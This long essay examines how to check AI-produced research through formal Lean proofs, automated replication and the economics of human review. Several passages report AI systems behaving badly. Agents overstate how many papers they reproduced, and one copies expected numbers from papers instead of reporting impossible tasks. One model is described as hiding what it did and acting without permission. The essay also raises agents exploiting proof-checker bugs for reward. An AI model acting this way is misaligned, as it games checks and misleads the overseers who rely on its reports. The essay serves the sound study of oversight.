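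A kernel without bugs never accepts an invalid proof, and it stays reliable on long proofs, unlike a person who has time to check only 5 claims out of 80. But it rejects an argument with even a small gap that any mathematician could fill, so someone has to write out every step. In 2008 the mathematician Thomas Hales gave the standard estimate of this labour as one week per textbook page.

### Thirteen million lines in eleven days

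AI has since greatly reduced that labour. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, and checking it took months, according to Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. His first version, from 1993, had an error that he needed Richard Taylor's help to fix.

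In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had written a complete Lean proof in 11 days. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that the agents proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them, with only occasional high-level guidance from people.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise part of a proof of the same theorem. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled Anthropic's code and that the proof passed comparator, a tool that checks whether an untrusted proof establishes a given statement. Compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. Buzzard estimates that the proof covers thousands of pages of literature. At a week a page, every thousand pages would take one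 person about 20 years.

Buzzard also wrote that mathematicians learn essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the work, because he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right. The Riemann Hypothesis was a harder test, since nobody knew whether it was true. It states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, lie on one line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

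Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. But a day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in this one. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran several checkers on it. One independent kernel, nanoda, took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. A person reading one line a second without a break would need about 200 days.

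Even Alpöge hasn't mastered all the mathematics in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as "presenting the world with a complete argument" before he had mastered it. Specialists accepted the result although no person, including Alpöge, had read the proof in full.

### What people still have to trust

They could do this because they had checked the few things that a kernel's approval depends on.

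| What people have to trust | What could go wrong | How people checked it for the Riemann proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proof kernel | A bug lets a false proof through | They ran Lean's own kernel and several independent ones |
| The compiler and hardware | A fault makes a sound kernel give the wrong answer | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file |
| The axioms | The proof relies on an extra assumption | Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms |
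| The formal statement | The theorem differs from the question people care about | Two tools matched it to Mathlib's definition, which experts had already vetted |

*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports the axiom check. The check is quick because Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses. If an agent had assumed the Riemann Hypothesis somewhere in the 17 million lines, the assumption would have appeared in that list.

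The list of axioms can also reveal shortcuts. For long calculations, Lean lets a proof run compiled code and use the answer, which means trusting the compiler and the code as well as the kernel. In September the security company Trail of Bits used a fault in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking the proof as checked. The kernel was sound. Someone who saw only the blue tick would have believed the proof, but listing its axioms would have shown that it relied on compiled code.

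### One false proof, two faulty checkers

Kernels have bugs too, and AI systems now help to find them. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program alongside the kernel, so it didn't affect people who used comparator.

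A more serious case followed three days later. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to de Moura, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check part of an unusual kind of definition, and the proof hid an invalid expression there. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, a statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" anything.

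This bug also got past comparator, according to the notes from Lean (2026). Nanoda should have caught it, since it did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but a recent version had an unrelated bug that happened to make it wrongly accept the hidden expression. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the original bug because its developers had copied that part of its design from Lean's kernel.

De Moura's team submitted a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because getting past both checkers took two separate bugs. This reasoning is reassuring for accidental errors, which would rarely trigger unrelated bugs in both kernels.

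A search that can run both kernels is different, because it can look for a proof that exploits a bug in each. Kumar thinks the overlap with nanoda's bug was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen a report of that bug. An agent rewarded whenever a kernel accepts its work could exploit the kernel's bugs, as other agents exploited faulty GPU benchmarks.

The Riemann proof had stronger protection. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof. All the checkers worked on a copy of the Riemann proof stripped of any code that could interfere with them. This still requires some trust, because the soundness proofs assume that the underlying axioms are consistent, and another program had to check those proofs. But a fault would have to get through several small programs that many people have examined, which is much better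 than relying on one large test harness.

### Does the formal statement match the question?

No kernel can tell whether a theorem means what its author intended. Someone has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses.

The statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis takes a few lines. It is the claim that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. Details like this can make a formal statement easier or harder to prove than the original question.

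Mathlib's definition existed long before the proof, which helped a great deal. New results don't usually have a vetted statement already. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for fluid flow, with several hundred thousand lines of Lean. Mathematicians checked the Lean code with programs they had written themselves, and the proof passed. But in October they were still debating whether it answered the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

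AI research offers easy ways to make a similar mistake. Suppose an agent sets out to prove that a training method always reaches the best possible model. To keep the proof simple, it assumes that the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. It also assumes that the slope never exceeds some limit G. Each assumption appears in textbooks. But for a strongly convex loss, the slope at any point x satisfies

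slope at x ≥ μ × (distance from x to the minimum)

where μ is a positive number that measures the curvature. At any distance greater than G/μ, the slope must exceed G. No loss function can satisfy both assumptions everywhere, so the theorem is about nothing. The kernel would accept it, and would equally accept a proof that the method reaches the best model in one step.

People can test a statement in addition to reading it. Here, they could ask the agent to prove formally that at least one loss function meets the assumptions, and the agent would fail. Sutherland did something similar for the Riemann proof by checking that it could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

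Reading the statement is still human review, but it costs much less than reading the proof. Suppose it costs $50 instead of $200, with the usual 30% miss rate and $10,000 loss. By the break-even formula, reading statements pays until 99.3% of the agent's statements are faithful. The cost also doesn't rise with the length of the proof, and reviewers need to vet a definition in a shared library only once for all the proofs that use it.

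### Seven hundred manuscripts to read

OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how much reviewers must still read when only some results have formal proofs. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The day after publication, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

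Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The actual error rate could be lower, since some revisions only clarified the text, or higher, since readers had barely started. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at that point. A mathematician has to find any sign errors in the rest by hand. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain mistakes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

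A Lean proof doesn't show that a result is new or worth having, so specialists have to judge both for all 372 families. To build on a result, they also have to work out why it is true. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes mathematicians now using Lean proofs as time-stamps to claim a theorem before they write a readable account.

Ravi expects human understanding to become the bottleneck in AI-driven science, and notes that it gets far less investment than generating and verifying results. Buzzard still plans to write a guide to the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and doubts Anthropic will write one. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already drafted an explanation of the Riemann proof. Such explanations take a long time to write, but anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needn't wait for them. They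 matter more to people who have to decide which question to work on next.

### Where claims in AI research stand

Most AI research isn't mathematics. The survey by Ding and colleagues ranks the evidence for a research result in eight tiers. Sound formal verifiers such as Lean are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical oracles, meaning measurements of the real world. The bottom three tiers are human judgement, weak signals and model opinion, so human review ranks low.

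Ding and colleagues argue that the AI systems with the clearest record of real discoveries have had an automatic verifier. AlphaTensor, for instance, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices and kept only those that were algebraically correct. A physical measurement is a weaker check because someone has to interpret it. Researchers reported that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab had made dozens of new compounds, but other scientists later questioned how it had identified them.

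Many claims in AI research have one part that a small checker can certify and another that it can't.

| Claim | What a small checker can certify | What people still have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This training method converges | The theorem follows from its assumptions | Whether real models meet the assumptions |
| These two GPU kernels are equivalent | Their outputs never differ by more than a stated amount | Whether that amount is small enough |
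| The new model has a lower loss on a fixed test | The reported loss follows from the recorded outputs | Whether the gain is luck, and whether it matters elsewhere |
| This method makes models more honest | Scores on a chosen test, computed from recorded answers | Whether the test measures honesty |

Convergence proofs can be checked the most rigorously. A standard theorem covers gradient descent (repeatedly stepping downhill) on a smooth convex loss. If each step is 1/L times the slope, where L limits how quickly the slope changes, then after k steps the loss is within LD²/(2k) of its minimum, where D is the starting distance from the minimum. Lean can certify this theorem, but the loss of a large neural network isn't convex, so the theorem may be of little use for predicting a real training run.

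A formal statement that two GPU kernels (which are unrelated to proof kernels) are equivalent needs a tolerance, because computers round their answers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁷) + 1 gives 1, while 10¹⁷ + (−10¹⁷ + 1) gives 0. Two correct GPU kernels that add numbers in a different order can therefore disagree, and a theorem that they always give identical results would be false. The tolerance can also be too loose. If an agent proved that its softmax kernel is within 0.01 of the right answer on long rows of similar numbers, the proof could be valid for a kernel that returns only zeros, because the right answers on such rows can all be smaller than 0.01.

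When the claim is a lower loss on a fixed test, most of the evidence comes from running programs rather than from proof. In the learning-rate example, where the score is the number of right answers, a small program can confirm from the recorded answers that the new model got 316 right and the old one 305. Lean can then check a proof that, if the 500 questions are independent random draws, each measured score has at least a 95% chance of being within about 6.1 percentage points of the true score. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and it is wide because the inequality holds whatever the true score is. But no proof can establish that the questions were random draws, or that the model hadn't seen them in training.

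A claim about honesty depends most on judgement. A researcher could replace it with a narrower claim, such as "the model contradicted its own notes in fewer of these 1,000 conversations". A program can check that claim if it can recognise a contradiction, but if another AI model has to do so, the evidence is of the weakest kind. Even with a perfect count, we wouldn't know whether the model is more honest or has learned to keep misleading notes.

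### How much more can researchers put in checkable form?

People who expect formal checking to spread mostly cite its falling cost. De Moura told Superinteressante that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so companies did it only in critical areas such as cryptography. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification part of mainstream software engineering. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) proposes formal verification as a way for people to oversee AI systems whose work they can't read, and notes that Amazon's cloud business already uses Lean to verify the language that controls access to its services.

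A test of lean-zip, a file-compression program, gives some idea of what verification achieves. The program has a formal proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes setting a Claude agent to attack it with more than 105 million automated runs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the Lean software that the program runs on, and a way to make an unverified part of the program hang.

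The result supports formal proof where people use it, but also shows that a proof's value depends heavily on what they choose to prove. The central theorem about lean-zip would hold even for a program that left files unchanged, since "decompressing" such a file also returns the original. To find out whether lean-zip makes files smaller, a user would have to measure them.

The main objection to relying on proof is that the most important claims in AI research are empirical. Whether a method works on a larger model, or makes a model safer among real users, depends on facts about the world that can't be derived from axioms. A proof kernel would also have caught almost none of the agents' errors of judgement in the shadow evaluations. Recasting the work in a form that can be proved could even do harm if researchers drifted towards questions that are easy to formalise.

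So far the evidence favours a limited version of the optimists' view. Formal proof could plausibly take over much of the checking of training code and data handling, and perhaps of GPU kernels once the tools cover more of them. There is no comparable evidence that it could check claims about how models behave.

Even this limited version could save reviewers a lot of work. In the learning-rate example, the company could require a proof that the old and new programs take the same number of steps, use the same data in the same order and differ only in the learning rate. An agent would write the proof, and a person would read the three short statements it proves. The accidental extra training steps would make the proof impossible, and the reviewer could spend the time saved deciding whether 11 more right answers out of 500 justify changing a large training run.

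## Can automated replication take the reviewer's place?

Repeating an experiment can test whether a new learning-rate schedule makes models better at maths, which a formal proof can't show. If agents repeated the experiments, a company could check every important result and ask a person to look only at those that came out differently.

### Three ways to repeat an experiment

Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to see whether it gives the same numbers. Replication means testing the same claim with new code, data or runs. Researchers can also try an idea in a new setting, such as a larger model. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a call for papers on reproducibility, lists these "generalizability studies" separately.

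In the learning-rate example, the agent's edit accidentally gave the new model 5% more training. Rerunning the code would repeat the mistake and reproduce the gain. A second agent that wrote its own code from the description might train both models for the same number of steps, and the gain could disappear. Trying the schedule on a larger model would show whether the finding is useful for the large training run.

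| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduction | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files | Bugs in the code, and luck if the random seeds are the same |
| Replication | Luck, coding slips, details missing from the description | A poor measure or unfair comparison that the second experiment copies |
| New setting | A conclusion that is too broad | Whether the original result was wrong or just doesn't carry over |

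The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* gives two reasons not to rely on a paper's original code. The code may contain bugs that improve the results, and if nobody can get the same results without it, the paper may have left out something essential.

### Running code that already exists

*CORE-Bench* (2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published paper. The agent gets the paper's code and data, installs the software it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent in 2024 scored 19% on the hardest version. According to Anthropic, AI systems saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

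Some of that rise came from fixing the measurement. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% inside the benchmark team's agent program and 78% inside Claude Code. Correcting the grading then raised the score to 95%, partly because the old grading penalised tiny rounding differences.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already saved in the files. The best agent still solved all 39 tasks in their corrected version.

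These scores don't show that nearly all published research can be reproduced, because the benchmark team chose papers whose code they could run themselves in under 45 minutes and asked about only some of each paper's results. Mistakes also add up over a whole paper. When Alizadeh's team tested Claude Code on social science, it got 93.4% of 221 tasks right but got everything right for only 78% of the 54 papers.

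The confidence that agents report doesn't help decide which reproductions a person should check. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly and found that the agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing would.

Agents can still make human checking faster. In a small randomised experiment by the same team, people who worked with an agent reproduced papers in less than half the time taken by people without one. Everyone with an agent finished within the three-hour limit, but a fifth of the unaided attempts did not.

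### Rebuilding a result from the paper

Agents do much worse when they have to write the code themselves. PaperBench uses 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. It withholds the original code and gives partial credit using detailed marking schemes written with the papers' authors. Alizadeh and colleagues cite early scores of 27% for the best agent and 41% for human experts.

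Newer models complete more of each replication but rarely finish one. On the 93 tasks in *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which covers several sciences, GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average. It passed the 90% threshold for full reproduction on only 13 tasks (14%).

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the released materials matter. It tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Each agent had one attempt per paper to run an experiment and recover a number chosen in advance from that paper.

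| What the authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
| --- | --- |
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the best systems might do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their allowed computing time on average, so lack of time was not the main problem. The agents' most common mistake was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 runs.

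In another 76 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but got a number too far from the published one. Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether the agent, the paper or chance was responsible, because no person had repeated the experiments on the same machines.

Developers can also train agents for replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small model to direct OpenAI's Codex in recreating figures from papers. On papers from fields outside its training, it scored 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. An AI judge did the scoring, but when it preferred the trained model's work, human experts tended to as well.

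### What happened when agents checked whole conferences

In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers accepted at ICML. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports the results for 2,226 papers:

- 51% had at least one claim that an automated judge considered verified.
- 12% (266 papers) were fully reproduced.
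- 23% had at least one claim that a team had falsified or contested.
- 11% (242 papers) got conflicting results from different teams.

The 23% is not an error rate for the conference. Some of the falsifications were themselves wrong; for example, the organisers withdrew one because the replication had compared running times in different units. Many other attempts were inconclusive because materials were missing or the test was too small.

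That case appears in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a smaller audit with more human involvement. An agent checked 133 figures and tables from 36 papers before publication, and 85 failed. The audit concluded that 68 of these failures needed no action from the papers' authors. A check can fail, for instance, because the data are private or the full experiment takes too long to run. Of the 48 figures and tables that passed, three did need clarification or repair.

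After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues with authors. The authors' responses and further checks settled all of them, although some results were still not reproduced. If the organisers had treated every failed check as an error, they would have raised more than four times as many issues.

Agents' own reports can't replace this review. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but an AI auditor that examined the logs counted 73. One agent claimed 43 successes where the auditor counted 10, while another claimed 19 where the auditor counted 27. The auditor can also be wrong, though it agreed fairly well with human graders.

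Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to automated replication of small experiments. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes agents that reanalysed ten management studies using different reasonable methods, at a median cost of $56 each. Grading an agent's work can cost as much as the work itself. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of grading all 20 PaperBench papers at about $832.

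| Task | Cost per paper |
| --- | --- |
| Rerun released code (Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, from the leaderboard page *Claude Code*) | About $2 |
| Try to recover one main result (Salunkhe and colleagues) | $12 per attempt, $66 per confirmed success |
| Grade a rebuilt paper (PaperBench) | About $42 |
| Reanalyse the original data in other ways (*When AI Analysts Disagree*) | $28 to $96 |

All of these are well below the $200 that a human review costs in the running example.

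### How much more should we believe a replicated result?

Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work. Each experiment detects a real effect 80% of the time (80% power) and gives a false positive for 5% of the ideas that don't work. The agents will report 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% of their positive results will be right.

Suppose other agents try to replicate all 125 findings with new experiments of the same quality. On average, 64 of the true findings and 2.25 of the false ones pass, so about 97% of the findings that pass are true. Each independent success multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16.

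That is almost exactly the running example's break-even reliability of 97.1%. A second independent replication would raise reliability to 99.8%, so the company could stop reviewing the findings that passed.

But suppose a fifth of the false positives come from a design flaw that produces the same false result in every replication. Nine of the 45 false findings then always pass, along with about 1.8 of the other 36. Only 86% of replicated findings are true (64 out of 74.8), and another replication lowers this to 85%, because each round loses a fifth of the true findings but none of the nine flawed ones.

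Larger replications would lose fewer true findings. But even if they lost none and removed every chance error, 9 of the remaining 89 findings would still be wrong, so repetition could not raise the share of correct findings above 90%.

Replication therefore removes chance results and coding errors, but leaves wrong measures, confounds (other differences that explain the result) and overly broad conclusions. One paper examined at the ICML event had an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler added to make texts the same length. Another claim examined there held in short experiments but failed in longer ones. Repeating the original experiments exactly would have confirmed both results. Abid concludes that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions and interpret long-run behaviour.

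At 86%, the $200 human review would still prevent about $1,000 of losses on average. That assumes the reviewer catches 70% of design flaws, which may be optimistic because they are harder to see than a wrong number. The reviewer could concentrate on what the experiment measured and whether the conclusion follows, without needing to recheck the statistics or read every line of code.

A failed replication is weaker evidence against a finding than it looks. In the example without design flaws, about 59 findings fail to replicate, and 16 of them are true. A failure is even weaker evidence if the agent is bad at replication. Suppose it succeeds on only 15% of true findings, as the best agent did on papers without code, and passes 5% of false ones. A success then raises our confidence in a finding from 64% to 84%, but a failure lowers it only to 61%. A company that discarded every finding this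 agent couldn't replicate would lose 85% of its true findings.

### When the same model does both experiments

If the same model writes both the original experiment and the replication, it may make the same mistake in both, such as adding the extra training steps. This is another shared blind spot, and it increases the proportion of false findings that replicate every time.

| Share of false findings that always replicate | Right after one replication | Right after two |
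| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 94% | 96% |
| 20% | 86% | 85% |
| 50% | 73% | 69% |

Nobody seems to have measured this share for AI research agents. A company could estimate it by planting flaws in some experiments and counting how often the replications repeat them.

An agent can also lose its independence by seeing the answer. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that were impossible because code or data were missing. Claude Code correctly reported this every time when it had only the study's files. When it also had the published paper, it reported this only 63% of the time, because it tended to take the expected number from the text. Access to the paper slightly improved its overall score, so a company that looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

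The replicating agent should therefore get the claim and the method without the reported result. Falck and colleagues do this by blacking out the figure their agent must recreate. A company could also use a model from a different developer and have it write a new evaluation harness, so that a bug in the old one can't produce the same false gain twice.

However, more independence makes failures harder to interpret, because an agent without the original code has more chances to misunderstand the method. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested agents on social-science papers without giving them the original code. The best combination of model and agent program produced near-perfect recreations of twice as many tables as the worst. When a replication's results differ from the original's, some of the difference may therefore come from the choice of replicating agent.

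One solution is to have an agent first replicate the claim from the description alone. If the results differ, it gets the original code and looks for the cause. A person needs to step in only if the agent can't explain the difference or the explanation affects a decision.

### Experiments too expensive to repeat

Salunkhe and colleagues chose tasks that needed at most 96 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip, and priced those hours at $192. From each paper, they picked the cheapest experiment that still supported the paper's main claim. Even so, only 1 of 48 attempts in the most expensive group succeeded. The agents used 6% of the available computing time, so at this scale their ability limited them.

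Cost limits the replication of large training runs. If a replication catches 95% of the wrong results among the findings that are right 64% of the time, it prevents an error in about 34% of cases. Even ignoring the good results it would wrongly reject, repeating a $1 million run makes sense only if acting on a wrong result would cost about $3 million or more.

Checks that take less compute also verify less. Dong and colleagues describe how, at another conference, MLSys 2026, an agent read some authors' training logs instead of repeating the training. This can show that the reported numbers match the logs, but not that another run would give the same result.

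A company could also save copies of the model during training and rerun a few short stretches between them. Rerunning 2% of a $1 million run would cost about $20,000 and could reveal whether the recorded code and data reproduce the logged behavior, but the original result might still have been due to luck. Many small runs can measure well how much results vary by chance, but they test a different claim from the original run.

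### The records that routine replication needs

To check a result, a reviewer needs random seeds or execution traces as well as code. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% had released code but only 38% had released seeds or traces. These figures cover only public releases, so a company may keep better records internally. The sample is also small and includes five systems from neighbouring fields such as chemistry.

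A checker can repeat a particular run by using the same random seed, although hardware differences can still change the results. Traces, which record each step an agent took, can show how many other runs it tried before reporting the best one.

Waks and Glocker propose that agents export the approved study plan, with a list of every required run, along with the paper. If the plan calls for 24 runs and only 20 succeed, the record has to account for the other four. A reader who saw only the 20 results might find them consistent. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a similar package, which would replace the usual narrative paper with the reasoning, runnable code, abandoned attempts and raw evidence for each claim.

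For the learning-rate experiment, a useful record would contain:

- the exact code, data and software versions, with the command that produces each reported number
- the planned runs and their seeds, including runs that failed or that the agent abandoned
- the model's answer to each of the 500 questions, and the harness that marked them
- the computing time used, and how close a repeat should come to count as a success
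- the claim itself, with the size and kind of model it is meant to cover

The checklist used by Dong and colleagues asks for several of these items for every figure and table. Salunkhe and colleagues could take computing time directly from the paper for only 20 of their 100 tasks and had to estimate it for the rest. An agent could record all of these items while it works, with little extra effort.

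The record has to come from a system the agent can't edit, or it could leave out its failed runs. The agent's explanations also call for some suspicion. Dong and colleagues found that authors' checklist answers influenced which code their auditing agent inspected and which problems it reported. They also cite a test of a different AI assistant in which unchanged papers got better evaluations after their checklist explanations were rewritten.

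## Which decisions still warrant human review as the stakes rise?

Break-even reliability depends on what an accepted error costs, so an agent can be reliable enough to go unreviewed on one decision but far too unreliable on another. The table applies the break-even formula to four decisions, using hypothetical dollar figures and assuming a reviewer who misses 30% of errors. The last column uses the 3/n rule to show how many error-free cases a company would need before it could drop review.

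| Decision | Cost of review | Loss from an accepted error | Highest error rate that justifies skipping review | Clean cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept the result of a one-GPU experiment | $200 | $250 | Any | None |
| Merge a change into shared training code | $200 | $100,000 | 0.29% | 1,050 |
| Start a frontier training run | $50,000 | $100 million | 0.07% | 4,200 |
| Release a model to the public | $500,000 | $5 billion | 0.014% | 21,000 |

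A $200 review of the one-GPU experiment would save only $175 on average even if every result were wrong, so it is never worth the money. The standard for shared code is strict, but a company could collect the required evidence. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, 25 developers merge about 1,100 changes a month.

Human review of a frontier training run, which produces a company's most capable model, is worthwhile unless fewer than one run in 1,400 has a serious error. No company can show that its error rate is this low by counting successes. A company that started ten such runs a year would need 420 years without a serious error. The runs would also have to be comparable, but each new one probably uses a larger model, different code and a newer agent.

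The conclusion holds even if the assumptions change a lot. A reviewer who missed 99% of errors would still be worth $50,000 if more than 5% of runs had a serious one. Delay makes more difference. If the review wrongly stopped 2% of sound runs, at a cost of $10 million each in idle chips and lost time, the tolerable error rate would rise to 0.36%. It would still be impractical to show that the error rate is below that, because it would take about 840 runs without a serious error.

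### Permanent losses and other people's losses

The formula assumes that the company can absorb a loss and carry on. That is reasonable for a wasted experiment but not for publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone can then copy them and nobody can recall them. A person can check a small experiment a week after accepting it, but has to check weights before the company publishes them.

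OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to choose which dangerous capabilities to prepare for. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development.

With losses this large, passing a review may not be enough. Bańka and Chudziak's rule is that a company should go ahead only if the chance that the decision is right is at least L/(V + L). Suppose a release is worth $1 billion (V) if it is safe and does $1 trillion of damage (L) if it isn't, so the threshold is 99.9%. If 99% of such releases are safe and the reviewer catches 70% of the unsafe ones, a release that passes is safe 99.7% of the time. That is below the threshold, so under this rule the company should still hold the release back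 or find a better check.

A company may also understate the loss if most of it falls on other people. If outsiders would bear 90% of the $5 billion in the table, a company that counted only its own share would tolerate an error rate of 0.14%, ten times too high. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks AI companies should train models only if they can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the damage were limited and the company could and did pay for it, but regards potentially unlimited damage, which no payment could cover, as very different.

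OpenAI has said that its own judgement isn't enough to decide whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. In September 2026 it wrote that nobody should pursue this until it can be done safely. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI added that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

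### How a cheap error becomes an expensive one

The $250 loss from a one-GPU experiment applies only if nobody builds on the result. But companies run small experiments largely to decide what to put into big ones. Suppose 1% of wrong results are used in a larger run and waste $1 million. The average loss from a wrong result is then $10,250, and break-even reliability is 97.2%. At that loss, review pays for itself for most agents, which it could never do at $250.

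The risk of error grows when results are combined. If each unreviewed finding has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a frontier run that uses 20 of them has a 46% chance of including at least one wrong finding.

A single setting can have the same effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a software flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. From May 2025 to April 2026, the flag switched off the filters on traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. It also switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so nobody could find the problem later without checking the raw transcripts. Reviewing the flag properly at the start would presumably have taken very little effort.

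Staged tests can catch errors before they become expensive. A company might try a change on one GPU, then on a medium-sized model, then in a rehearsal of the full run, and check it more carefully each time. If the later stages stopped 95% of the wrong results that would otherwise each have wasted $1 million, the average loss from a wrong small experiment would fall from $10,250 to $750. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, an agent that was right only 62% of the time could then run small experiments unreviewed. Reviewers could spend their time on the few changes that reached the later stages.

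Staging does little to catch errors that appear only at full scale, or a fault in an evaluation harness that every stage uses. Reviewers also need the power to stop the work at each stage. If a company has already booked the chips and announced the date, the last review may be a formality.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review to advance from sandboxed research to use by employees, and then to outside users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had already held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run that summer so that smaller runs and evaluations could first provide more evidence about the model's behaviour.

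A late stage of review has stopped at least one release. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing. According to thezvi, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. This shows that the reviewers were willing to reject a model, but it doesn't show how many bad models they would miss.

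### Safety cases in place of a track record

Without 4,200 comparable runs, a company needs another kind of evidence. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context.

A safety case can help because it divides one untestable claim into several that people can test. Take the claim that a frontier run has at most a 0.07% chance of an undetected serious error. A company could argue for it in three parts:

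- At most 10% of run plans contain a serious error.
- A small rehearsal misses at most 10% of those errors.
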